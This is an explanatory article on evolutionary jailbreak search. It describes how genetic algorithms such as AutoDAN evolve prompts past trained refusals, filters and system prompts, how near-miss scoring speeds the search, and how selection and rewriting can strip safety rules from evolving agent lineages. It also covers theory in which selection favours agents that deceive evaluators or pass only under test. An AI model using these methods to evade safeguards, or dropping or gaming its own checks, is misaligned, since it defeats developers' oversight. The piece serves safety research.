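# What evolutionary jailbreak search shows about how selection wears down AI safeguards

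## What prompt safeguards are and how evolutionary search works on prompts

Evolutionary jailbreak search is a family of automated methods for finding text that makes a large language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A program keeps a pool of candidate texts, tries them on the model, scores the replies, and rewrites the best-scoring texts to make the next pool. Researchers have published such methods since 2023, when *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) applied a genetic algorithm to the task.

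Most of this work is safety testing, since developers want to find weaknesses before anyone else does. But the results also bear on an argument about AI agents whose prompts, memory and code change from one version to the next. The argument is that if selection over text gets past safeguards so readily, safeguards will wear away in any line of agents that evolves. Whether that follows depends on what the safeguards consist of and what is evolving.

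### Trained refusals, system-prompt rules and text filters

A prompt is the text a model receives before it replies, including standing instructions, the user's message, and any attached documents. A prompt-level safeguard is a protection whose effect depends on that text. Developers tend to combine several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan, which lists safety training, system prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs.

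Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, a habit called trained refusal. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because the habit is stored in the weights, editing a prompt can't delete it. Whether the model refuses still depends on how a request is worded, because it learned to refuse from examples with particular wordings.

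In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. The usual refusal starts with a stock apology and then gives a reason. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on such refusals, declined to explain how to blow up a balloon and complied with only 39% of the requests in a benchmark of harmless requests that sound dangerous. When the training refusals kept the reason but dropped the apology, compliance rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Training on the stock apology had apparently tied the model's refusals to alarming words more than to meaning.

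The balloon example errs on the side of caution. The same mechanism should produce the opposite error, where a harmful request in unalarming words doesn't trigger a refusal. It is less clear how strong the effect is in large commercial models, and it may be fading. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found 72% of them identical, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

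Research on models' internal activity points to a further weakness. *Minionese* (2026) reviews experiments that located refusal as a direction in this activity. Suppressing that direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds several such directions, which are associated with different styles of refusal. One of the studies reviewed in *Minionese* distinguishes recognizing harm from refusing. Under a successful jailbreak, a model may still represent the request internally as harmful but answer it anyway. An attacker therefore need not disguise the harm, because wording that prevents the refusal can be enough.

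A system-prompt rule is a safety instruction in the standing text that a model or agent reads before each task. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes system prompts as application-specific instructions from the model developer or application designer, usually placed ahead of other input. The rule is ordinary text stored outside the model's weights, so whoever controls the file can change it in a minute. The AI company xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to the system prompt of one of its deployed models and published them later, according to an update to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

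Such a rule works only because training taught the model to obey it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which a few hard rules outrank developers' instructions and users' requests. It also says that training can never cover every situation, so the model's behavior depends on the wording of both the rule and the message that tests it. Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* treats writing these rules as trial and error, since a rule that is too broad makes the model refuse too often, and one that is too narrow or is overridden by a user's prompt lets unsafe content through.

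A text filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. It may be a word list or a second, smaller model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents one such guard model, points out that a category like violence or cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate uses, so the guard has to learn a boundary within each topic. Filters also work only from text, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that obfuscation or indirect phrasing often gets past them and that harmful intent may be spread over several turns of a conversation. It suggests adding monitors that read the model's internal activity, which in many cases are harder to bypass. Those monitors are not prompt-level safeguards in the same sense, and findings about refusals and filters do not automatically apply to them.

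### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. NIST defines the term slightly more broadly to include any direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output. The target model is the model under attack. The judge is whatever determines if a reply counts as a success, and it may be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, another language model or a person.

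The attack success rate is the usual measure, but studies define it differently, so a rate of 90% can mean quite different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed, while most studies report the fraction of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. Some studies allow one reply per request, while others allow hundreds and count the attack as successful if even one gets through. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the share of prompts in a final collection that draw an unsafe reply.

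The number of attempts an attacker gets matters for real systems too. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection attacks against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking, but the hostile text gets mixed into a prompt that a trusted party wrote. Success rates had been falling slightly, but attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

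In a static test of a safeguard, evaluators run a fixed list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test they optimize the attack against that safeguard. Developers routinely generate attacks and train their models to resist them, so a good score on a static test may show only that the model was trained on those attacks. Evolutionary search is one way to run an adaptive test.

### The evolutionary loop

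Suppose someone wants a prompt that makes a model answer factual questions in fewer words. They write a population of four candidates: "Answer the question", "Reply in one short sentence", "Give only the fact asked for" and "Be brief". They run the model on the same 20 questions with each candidate. A candidate's fitness, the score that decides which candidates get copied, is the number of questions the model answers correctly in 15 words or fewer. Say the scores are 2, 6, 8 and 4.

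Selection comes next. A common scheme, roulette-wheel selection, gives each candidate a chance of becoming a parent in proportion to its fitness:

*P*(candidate *i*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the candidate's score and *n* is the population size. The scores add up to 20, so each draw has a 40% chance of picking "Give only the fact asked for" and a 10% chance of picking "Answer the question". Suppose the program draws the second and third candidates. Crossover combines parts of both into "In one short sentence, give only the fact asked for." Mutation then changes something in the result, perhaps by adding "and do not restate the question". The program makes four offspring this way, scores them on the same questions, and keeps the best four of the eight prompts now in the pool. This cycle is one generation, and after ten or twenty generations the pool may hold prompts that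 nobody would have thought to write.

The word limit alone would have been a poor fitness score because, without the condition that answers be correct, selection would have favored any prompt that got the model to say "Yes" to everything. Selection favors prompts that score well, even when the score is wrong, so every jailbreak search that relies on an imperfect judge carries the same risk.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this loop to ordinary language tasks. On seven text-classification datasets, a small open model called Alpaca-7b averaged 71% accuracy with hand-written instructions and 76% with prompts from the genetic algorithm. The gain was very uneven across datasets. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 71%. The model's weights did not change, so the whole difference came from the wording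 of the prompts.

Evolutionary search on prompts became practical when researchers used language models to perform crossover and mutation. Traditional operators alter each element of a candidate independently, which works for strings of numbers but ruins sentences. Swapping a random word in "Reply in one short sentence" would probably produce nonsense and waste a test. Guo and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 combine and rewrite the parent prompts. *Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, 2023) had already shown a simple way to do this. The program pastes a few parents into a prompt, and the model continues the pattern with texts that resemble them. The method worked on sentences, equations and Python code.

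Readable offspring help an attacker in two ways. More of them are worth testing, because a rewrite usually keeps the meaning that made its parent succeed. They also get past filters that look for improbable strings of characters. Liu and colleagues note that such filters easily catch the gibberish some earlier automated attacks produced. The procedure needs only the target's replies, not access to its weights.

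Using a language model to mutate prompts introduces biases, though. *ESPO* (2026) reports that evolved prompts tend to grow longer because each round adds another rule or caveat, and it attributes this partly to relying on a single kind of mutation with one set of biases. Searches can also settle too early on variations of one successful idea. Quality-diversity search counters this by keeping the best candidate of each of many kinds, so a mediocre prompt of a rare kind survives and may later become the parent of a good one.

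### An evolving input and an evolving agent

A jailbreak search evolves the attacker's text without changing the target model's weights, system prompt or filters. Each generation inherits wording from the one before, and the search selects for wording that gets past the safeguard. Any weakness it finds was there from the start. Selection "wears down" the safeguard only in the loose sense that attackers learn more about it.

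An agent lineage is a series of agents, each of which inherits its prompt, memory, tools or code from an earlier one, with changes. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer that evolves an AI system's prompts in this way. It picks an existing version of the system, runs it on a small batch of tasks, and has a language model read the record of what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts, leaving the weights unchanged. If the new version scores better than its parent on the batch, the program adds it to the pool and records its ancestry. Across six tasks, the method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs, so developers have good commercial reasons to evolve prompts even if they aren't thinking about safety.

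In such a lineage, the safeguard can itself evolve. A system-prompt rule is part of the text the optimizer rewrites, and if one version drops it, all its descendants start without it. A trained refusal is safer because frozen weights pass down unchanged, but the evolved prompt surrounds every request and could happen to weaken the refusal much as a jailbreak does. The search can't change a filter outside the agent unless the agent can edit the code that calls it.

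Selection is aimed when the score rewards breaking the safeguard, and incidental when the score rewards something else and the safeguard is weakened as a side effect. The algorithm can be the same in both cases. Agrawal and colleagues also used their optimizer to search for adversarial prompts.

### Four questions

The claim that evolutionary jailbreak search predicts the decay of safeguards in agent lineages combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

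If search succeeded against one small open model from 2023, that would show little about whether it can defeat the safeguards of current systems, which combine trained refusals with filters and other monitors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers have made models more robust but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Whether search defeats a safeguard may well depend on whether the safeguard is a refusal, a rule or a filter.

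The speed of the search matters because a weakness that takes fifty attempts to find is a different problem from one that takes a million. Speed can be measured in queries to the target, generations, hours or dollars, and a figure in one unit does not convert easily into another. For an agent lineage, the natural unit is probably generations, which jailbreak studies can run very quickly by testing thousands of candidates in an afternoon.

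An evolutionary search may succeed because of selection or only because it makes many tries. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 1% and the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, without any evolution. To show that selection helps, an experiment has to compare the evolving search with an equal number of tries in which no candidate inherits anything from an earlier success. This comparison matters for agents because a lineage adds inheritance to repeated tries.

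Selection can also remove a safeguard that nobody is trying to remove. Suppose the prompt for short answers had started with a rule telling the model to add a warning to any answer about drug doses. The warning would take the answer past 15 words, so versions without the rule would score higher, and the rule would disappear within a few generations. Real optimizers exert this kind of pressure. *MOPrompt* (2025) evolves prompts for accuracy and for the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for), so every sentence counts against the prompt, including safety rules. The prompt growth that *ESPO* describes has the opposite effect, since an optimizer that keeps adding caveats may leave an old rule in place. Much also depends on the test questions. Selection would have protected the warning rule if a few questions had counted a missing warning as a wrong answer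 and left room for it in the word limit.

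## What theory predicts about selection and safeguards

Suppose a model answers a particular harmful request 1% of the time. By the retry formula from the previous section, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* with *p* = 0.01, an attacker who repeats the same request has a 26% chance of success within 30 tries and a 39% chance within 50. Reaching a 90% chance takes 230 tries.

Now let the attacker work in generations of ten candidates, copying and altering the better ones, and suppose the chance per try doubles each generation, from 1% to 2% to 4%. The attack fails only if every candidate in every generation fails, so after three generations the chance of success is

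1 − (0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.96¹⁰) ≈ 51%

After five generations, or 50 tries, it is 96%, against 39% for blind retrying.

This result depends on the assumption that *p* doubles each generation. If *p* grew by a tenth each generation instead, 50 tries would give a 46% chance of at least one success, which is not much better than asking again. The example also ignores the 90% chance that the whole first generation fails, given ten candidates at 1% each. If the judge reports only success or failure, all ten then score zero, and the attacker has no reason to copy one rather than another. For *p* to rise before the first success, the judge has to score near misses higher than hopeless attempts.

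### Requests of unequal difficulty

The retry formula applies to a single request, but published success rates usually average over many. If each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which falls exponentially because each extra try multiplies it by a constant factor. Averaged failure rates often fall much more slowly, roughly as a power law *k*^−*b*, in which each doubling of the tries multiplies the failure rate by a constant factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows how averaging the exponential declines of individual requests can produce a power law.

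Let *f*(*p*) describe how common requests of each difficulty are. The average failure rate after *k* tries is then

*F*(*k*) = ∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* *f*(*p*) d*p*, taken from 0 to 1

If every value of *p* is equally common, the integral is 1/(*k* + 1), so 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 tries and 1% after 99. If every request instead had *p* = 50%, the same average, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after 9 tries. The difference comes entirely from the hard requests, those with low *p*. After *k* tries the attacker has broken nearly every request with *p* well above 1/*k*, so the attacker's failure rate tracks the share of requests with *p* below about 1/*k*.

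The general case takes one more step. Suppose that near zero *f*(*p*) behaves like *Cp*^(*b* − 1), where *C* and *b* are constants. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*), and the integral becomes

*F*(*k*) ≈ *C* Γ(*b*) *k*^−*b*

where Γ(*b*), the gamma function, is just another constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in the average appears only if very hard requests pile up near zero in this way. That accounts for one model whose failure rate fell faster than any power law, since the attack had broken it on every request within the budget and no hard remainder was left.

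The exponent *b* can be used to forecast how often a model will resist more tries than were tested. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that difficulty follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate *b* from 100 tries per request. Going from 100 tries to 1,000 multiplies the share of requests on which every try fails by 10^−*b*. If *b* is 0.4, a model that resisted every try on half the requests after 100 tries would do so on a fifth of them after 1,000. The paper's forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

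Forecasts for many more tries are less certain. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that the power law holds exactly. In Biroli's account, each request has a baseline difficulty, and each random rewording adds a barrier of random height. Extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent rises slowly as tries accumulate, and a forecast that holds it fixed would overestimate the safeguard. Biroli fits five numbers per model and extrapolates from 100 rewordings to 10,000.

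Biroli excludes iterative searches such as AutoDAN because the model assumes that every rewording is an independent draw. But the model suggests that selection could act on differences between wordings of the same request, since some are more likely to work than others and remain so each time the attacker resubmits them. An evolutionary search has an advantage over independent draws if wordings that are likely to work tend to produce offspring that are also likely to work, but not if a wording's chance of success is unrelated to its parent's.

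So the shape of an averaged curve is weak evidence about evolution. The curve may flatten simply because the easy requests have run out, or be steep because there were few hard requests to begin with.

### Whether a working prompt must exist

All of this takes for granted that *p* is above zero for some wording. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which some prompt has to work. They treat a model's output as a mixture of two components:

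*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is the component that produces bad behavior, *P*₊ is the component that produces good behavior, and α is the weight of *P*₋ before anyone enters a prompt. A scoring function rates sentences from −1 to +1 for the behavior in question. In this framework, safety training makes α small.

A prompt then shifts the weights much as evidence shifts a belief. Each sentence that *P*₋ would be likelier to write than *P*₊ raises the odds that the model carries on as *P*₋. If a typical sentence from *P*₋ adds β to the logarithm of those odds, *n* sentences multiply the odds by e^(β*n*), and the two components draw level when *n* is about log(1/α)/β. The theorem itself guarantees that a prompt of

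(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average score to within ε of a negative ceiling that *P*₋ never rises above.

Because α appears only inside a logarithm, training the model to make the bad behavior rarer adds little to the length of the attack. Making the behavior a thousand times rarer adds 6.9/β sentences, which is less than one sentence if β is 10. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues put β between 5 and 20 and log(1/α) between 18 and 30.

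The paper extends the result to system prompts. Protective text at the start of the input increases the required attack length in proportion to its own length, so it delays the failure without ruling it out. In the paper's experiment, a default protective prompt added about one sentence to the attack. Sampling *n* replies and showing only the best-behaved one adds only log(*n*)/β to the required length. Conversation helps the defender somewhat more, because each refusal becomes part of the model's next input and shifts the odds back toward good behavior.

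The theorem that a long enough prompt can bring out bad behavior applies only if the model's bad component stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest of the model however long the text becomes. The weights must also stay frozen. In the popular version of the result, which leaves out these conditions, a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior with some remaining probability. A language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, but an unwanted string doesn't necessarily belong to a coherent bad component that a prompt can amplify. The experiments had to use a copy of a Llama 2 chat model, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in for the bad component *P*₋. They tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not help with crimes.

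An attacker may also be unable to find a jailbreak prompt that exists. Wolf and colleagues build theirs by sampling text from the badly behaved model, which an outside attacker doesn't have. If log(1/α) = 20 and β = 5, both within their estimated ranges, each sentence multiplies the odds of bad behavior by the same factor, but its probability goes from 0.005% after two sentences to 0.7% after three, 50% after four and 99% after five. An attacker who sees only the replies would notice almost nothing until the attack was nearly complete, though one who could read the model's internal probabilities would see steady progress all along.

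### The arithmetic of a lineage

The safeguard itself can disappear from a lineage of AI agents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that AI agents meet three conditions for evolution by natural selection: agents vary, later versions retain features of earlier ones, and some versions do better than others. These conditions make evolution possible, but whether a given safeguard spreads or vanishes depends on how much it hinders the agents that have it and how reliably it is copied.

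Consider a large population of agents in which a share *x* carries a safety rule. Carriers leave 1 − *s* copies for every copy that an agent without the rule leaves, so *s* is the fraction of fitness that the rule costs. The odds of carrying it, *x*/(1 − *x*), then shrink by the factor 1 − *s* each generation. Falling from 99% to 50% means going from odds of 99 to odds of 1, which takes

log 99 / −log(1 − *s*)

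generations. That is about 90 at *s* = 5% and 21 at *s* = 20%. The decline starts slowly. At a cost of 20%, 91% of the population still carries the rule after ten generations, and an auditor might conclude that the rule was safe. Twenty generations later only 11% carry it.

*s* measures the share of copies an agent loses by following the rule, which can differ a lot from the performance it loses. Under roulette-wheel selection, an agent that solves 19 problems where its rivals solve 20 has an *s* of 5%. Suppose the program instead keeps the better half of the population, copies each survivor twice, and measures scores without error. With the same one-problem handicap, agents without the rule then double their share every generation, going from 1% to more than half in six generations. Noisy scores weaken this effect because luck can hide a small handicap. In populations of ten or twenty agents,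 chance in which agents get copied may matter more than the selection method or the noise.

A rule can also disappear even if it doesn't put the agents that carry it at a disadvantage. If rewriting a prompt accidentally drops the rule 1% of the time and nothing restores it, the share of agents that still have it after *t* generations is 0.99^*t*, and half have lost it by generation 69. If rewrites also reinsert an equivalent rule in 0.5% of the agents that lack one, the share settles at a third instead of zero. It might settle higher with language models that tend to add caveats when they rewrite prompts, as *ESPO* found.

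Selection can also work in the safeguard's favor. Suppose a test penalizes agents without the rule, so that they leave a fraction *s* fewer copies, while rewriting still drops the rule at a rate *u*. The two forces balance when the share of unsafe agents is

*u*/*s*

With *u* at 1%, unsafe agents level off at 5% of the population if the penalty is 20%, and at 20% if the penalty is 5%. Even if a test removes every unsafe agent, 1% of each new generation is unsafe because rewriting keeps producing them. If the penalty is no larger than the rate of loss, the rule disappears even though selection favors it.

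If carrying the rule lowers an agent's fitness by 5%, developers' tests have to remove more than 5% of unsafe agents per generation for selection to favor the rule. Removing 10% gives agents with the rule a net advantage of about 5%, and unsafe agents then settle at about 19% of the population.

### The Price equation

These cases are all instances of one equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the 1970s. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it as

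*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is any measurable trait. For a safety rule, *z* is 1 if an agent carries the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average *z̄* is then the share of agents that carry the rule, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over one generation. An agent's fitness *w* is the number of copies it leaves, and *w̄* is the average fitness.

Cov(*w*, *z*), the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is negative if carriers of the rule leave fewer copies than average, positive if they leave more, and zero if the rule makes no difference. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring, and E averages this over the population, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. For a lineage of agents, that term covers any change to the rule during rewriting.

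In Frank's derivation of the equation, *q* is each type's share of the parents and *q*′ is the share of the next generation descended from that type. The change in the average trait is Σ*q*′*z*′ − Σ*qz*, where *z*′ is the average trait of a type's offspring. Adding and subtracting Σ*q*′*z* splits this into Σ(*q*′ − *q*)*z*, the effect of some types leaving more descendants than others, and Σ*q*′(*z*′ − *z*), the effect of offspring differing from their parents. Since *q*′ equals *qw*/*w̄*, the two sums are the equation's covariance and expectation terms.

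The equation predicts that rewriting errors remove a rule faster than selection does at first, and that selection becomes the faster of the two later. Suppose a rule lowers fitness by 5% and is dropped in 1% of rewrites. When 99% of agents carry it, selection removes 0.05 percentage points per generation and rewriting errors remove 0.99. When half carry it, selection removes 1.3 points and rewriting errors remove 0.5. Selection is slow at first because few agents lack the rule, and rewriting errors produce more of them. Together, the two take the share from 99% to below half in 32 generations, while selection alone would take 90 and rewriting errors alone about 70. A developer who wanted to preserve the rule would do well to start with the rewriting step.

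The equation is exact because it is an identity, so critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is one but argues that restating a quantity in a different form can still be informative. The more serious limit is that the equation covers only a single step. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits the geneticist Richard Lewontin with noticing that it cannot predict later generations by itself, because it needs the next generation's fitnesses and copying errors as separate inputs. The forecasts above work only because they hold *s* and *u* constant.

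### Agents that design their successors

Biologists can often treat mutation as small and random, but when a language model rewrites an agent, the change may be large and far from random, and the second term of the equation can outweigh the first. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this by replacing random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, and people decide how much computing power each lineage receives.

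In this model, fitness may not rise, because a line of programs might keep designing worse successors. But it rises to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy that will only ever copy itself. Harris then assumes that fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, real capability and skill at deceiving evaluators. Under the same conditions, selection drives both to their maximum.

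The same mathematics applies if deception is replaced with the time an agent saves by skipping a safety check. If the saving adds to fitness and nothing penalizes it, selection eventually produces agents that save as much of that time as possible. The result describes a limit, so this could take ten generations or ten million. Harris also leaves out communication between agents, merging of code, and any adjustment by agents or people to what others are doing.

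*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder claim, that safety always decays in an isolated society of agents that train on their own output. The argument starts from a standard theorem of information theory, which implies that if each generation learns only from the one before, it cannot know more about human safety standards than its predecessor did. This is correct, but it doesn't show that each generation must know less, since a society that copied itself perfectly would lose nothing.

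Wang and colleagues need further assumptions to show that safety decays. They assume that each generation trains on a finite sample. A safe behavior that occurs with probability *p* is missing from *N* samples with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for retries. For example, a behavior that occurs in one of every thousand outputs on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. They then assume that a behavior tends to become rarer when neither it nor anything similar appears in the sample. This is plausible for models that retrain on their own text, but it doesn't apply to a lineage whose weights stay frozen while its prompts evolve. The argument also requires isolation, which one outside check against human standards breaks. The proof therefore doesn't support the word "always" in the paper's subtitle.

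### Flat landscapes and safeguards that respond

Every forecast that selection will speed up the search assumes that some candidates score better than others. Evolutionary theorists picture fitness as a landscape, with similar candidates close together and height showing the score. On a plateau, neighboring candidates all score the same, so selection can't favor one over another.

Two standard puzzles show how much this matters. In both, a program must find a string of *n* ones by flipping random bits in its current string and keeping the result if it scores at least as well. In OneMax, the score is the number of ones, so each correct bit raises it, and the search takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. In Needle, every string except the right one scores zero. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (Doerr and Kelley, 2023) calculates the exact expected time for Needle, which is about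 1.58 × 2^*n* steps at the usual mutation rate. With 20 bits, Needle takes about 1.7 million steps on average, while OneMax takes perhaps a couple of hundred.

Guessing at random would take about 2²⁰, or one million, tests, so evolution does worse than chance on a plateau. *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes the search there as an undirected random walk. The extra factor of 1.58 arises because more than a third of the mutations change nothing, so the program tests the same string again.

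Between these extremes, Doerr and Kelley study a puzzle that gives credit only when a whole block of bits is right. The difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the block, not the length of the string. For an attacker, block length corresponds to the number of changes a prompt needs before its score improves. A safeguard that gives every failed candidate the same refusal makes that number large. The attacker can try to reduce it by using a judge that gives partial credit or by practicing on a weaker model that fails more gradually.

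If no test task triggers a safeguard, agents in a lineage score the same with or without it, so the fitness landscape is flat. Selection then neither removes nor preserves the safeguard, and its survival depends on how accurately each rewrite copies it.

The formulas also assume that the safeguard stays fixed during the search. If the developer instead issues a patch after every third generation that resets *p* to 1%, the earlier attacker whose chances double each generation succeeds within 60 tries 76% of the time, compared with 99.9% without patches. Patching after every generation lowers this to 45%, the same as blind retrying, because the attacker no longer benefits from inheritance. To reduce the benefit of retrying as well, the patch would have to lower *p* below 1%.

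A developer can do the same for a lineage by restoring a lost safeguard. If the safeguard lowers fitness by 20%, restoring it to 99% of agents every ten generations would keep it in more than 90% of them indefinitely. This works only if the developer can tell which agents have lost the safeguard. If the check relies on behavior during testing, agents that behave well only under test will pass, and selection will then favor the kind of deception that Harris describes.

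## The first measured searches: AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming

An evolutionary search gains nothing from selection when every candidate scores the same, so a jailbreak search depends heavily on how it scores failed attempts. The first substantial experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used three kinds of scoring. AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm with a finely graded score. GPTFuzzer adapts a method for finding software bugs and scores each reply as a success or a failure. Rainbow Teaming is a quality-diversity search that compares replies in pairs.

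The hardest targets for these searches included Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training. Vicuna and Guanaco, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning Meta's models, were much easier. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates were measured against an older generation of safeguards. The experiments are more useful for learning how much the starting prompts mattered, what made a search stall, and how well its prompts worked on other models.

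### AutoDAN

AutoDAN starts from an existing, human-written jailbreak. In 2022 chatbot users began sharing "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, in which they asked the model to play a character without restrictions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite one of these prompts into many variants, which became the first generation. The program then evolves a separate prompt for each harmful request.

AutoDAN changes both the sentences and the individual words in its prompts. Crossover swaps sentences between two parent prompts, and GPT-4 occasionally rewrites the result. Between these rounds, AutoDAN gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, blended with the word's earlier score so that one lucky result counts for less. High-scoring words then replace their near-synonyms in other prompts, so a useful word can spread through the population without the sentence in which it first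 appeared.

AutoDAN measures a prompt's fitness by how likely the target model is to begin its reply with a set phrase announcing that it will comply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of the whole phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The fitness score is the logarithm of that product, so it is negative and rises toward zero as the phrase becomes more likely. Calculating it requires access to the target's internal probabilities, which in practice restricts AutoDAN to models with published weights, whereas many other searches need only the replies.

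This score rewards near misses. If two prompts both draw a refusal but one raises the probability of compliance from one in a million to one in a thousand, selection can favor that one.

In each generation the highest-scoring prompts survive unchanged, which keeps the best score from falling. The program draws the parents of the remaining prompts by softmax selection, where a prompt with score *S*ᵢ has the chance

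*P*(*i*) = e^*S*ᵢ / (e^*S*₁ + e^*S*₂ + … + e^*S*ₙ)

Suppose four prompts score −2, −3, −4 and −5. The values of e^*S* are 0.135, 0.050, 0.018 and 0.007, which add up to 0.210, so the prompts have chances of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% in each draw. The score is the logarithm of the probability of the compliant opening, so e^*S* is that probability, and the draw is roulette-wheel selection on it.

Under softmax selection, a prompt that scores 10 points above the rest is about 22,000 times as likely as each of them to be drawn as a parent, so nearly every parent would be a copy of that prompt. Liu and colleagues found that a plain version of the algorithm soon stopped improving, while the version with the word-level search kept improving, but they don't attribute the stall to softmax selection.

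The search optimizes for a compliant opening in the target's reply but uses a different test to decide when to stop. A run ends when the reply contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, or after 100 iterations.

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on 520 harmful requests. Against Llama-2-7B-chat, the handwritten prompt alone succeeded on 2.3% of them, while AutoDAN succeeded on 60.8%. The success rate rose from 34% to 98% on Vicuna and from 36% to 98% on Guanaco. The search took about 715 seconds per request on a single A100 GPU, so all 520 would take a little over four days.

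GCG, the main rival attack at the time, uses the target model's gradients to choose which tokens to change. It succeeded on 45% of requests against Llama 2 and took about 920 seconds per request. A filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's success rate to zero but left AutoDAN's unchanged. In a smaller test, GPT-3.5 reworded each prompt before Vicuna received it. GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 6%, and AutoDAN's fell from 97% to 68%. AutoDAN prompts therefore seem to work largely because of their meaning, which survives rewording, although their exact wording also matters.

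The prompts were also partly specific to the requests they had evolved on. Liu and colleagues tried each prompt on the next 20 requests. The prompts worked 81% of the time on Vicuna but only 28% of the time on Llama 2, less than half the rate on the original requests. Against Llama 2's stronger safeguard, an attacker would often have to run the search again for a new request.

### AutoDAN and the system prompt

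All these tests ran Llama 2 without a system prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the genetic algorithm did poorly when Llama 2 had a robust system prompt. They compare this to vanishing gradients, a problem in training neural networks where the signal for adjusting the weights becomes too weak to use.

The comparison suggests a plateau. If a system prompt makes the compliant opening about equally unlikely for every candidate, even a graded score barely differs between them, and the softmax draw selects almost at random.

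AutoDAN did much worse in later tests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) set up a standard comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) tabulates AutoDAN's results from HarmBench and a related study. AutoDAN succeeded 66% of the time on Vicuna but only 0.5% on Llama 2, where simply asking the harmful question succeeded 0.8% of the time. Different requests and a stricter judge could account for the drop on Vicuna from the earlier 98%, but they are less likely to account for the drop on Llama 2 from 61%. A system prompt is one plausible cause of the Llama 2 drop, though the table doesn't isolate its effect.

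This failure is easy to overlook next to the headline figure of 60.8%. A system prompt is easy to delete, but it apparently stopped a search that had got past the trained refusal on most requests.

### GPTFuzzer

Fuzzing tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method to language models. Its search evolves templates, which are texts with a blank that any harmful question can fill.

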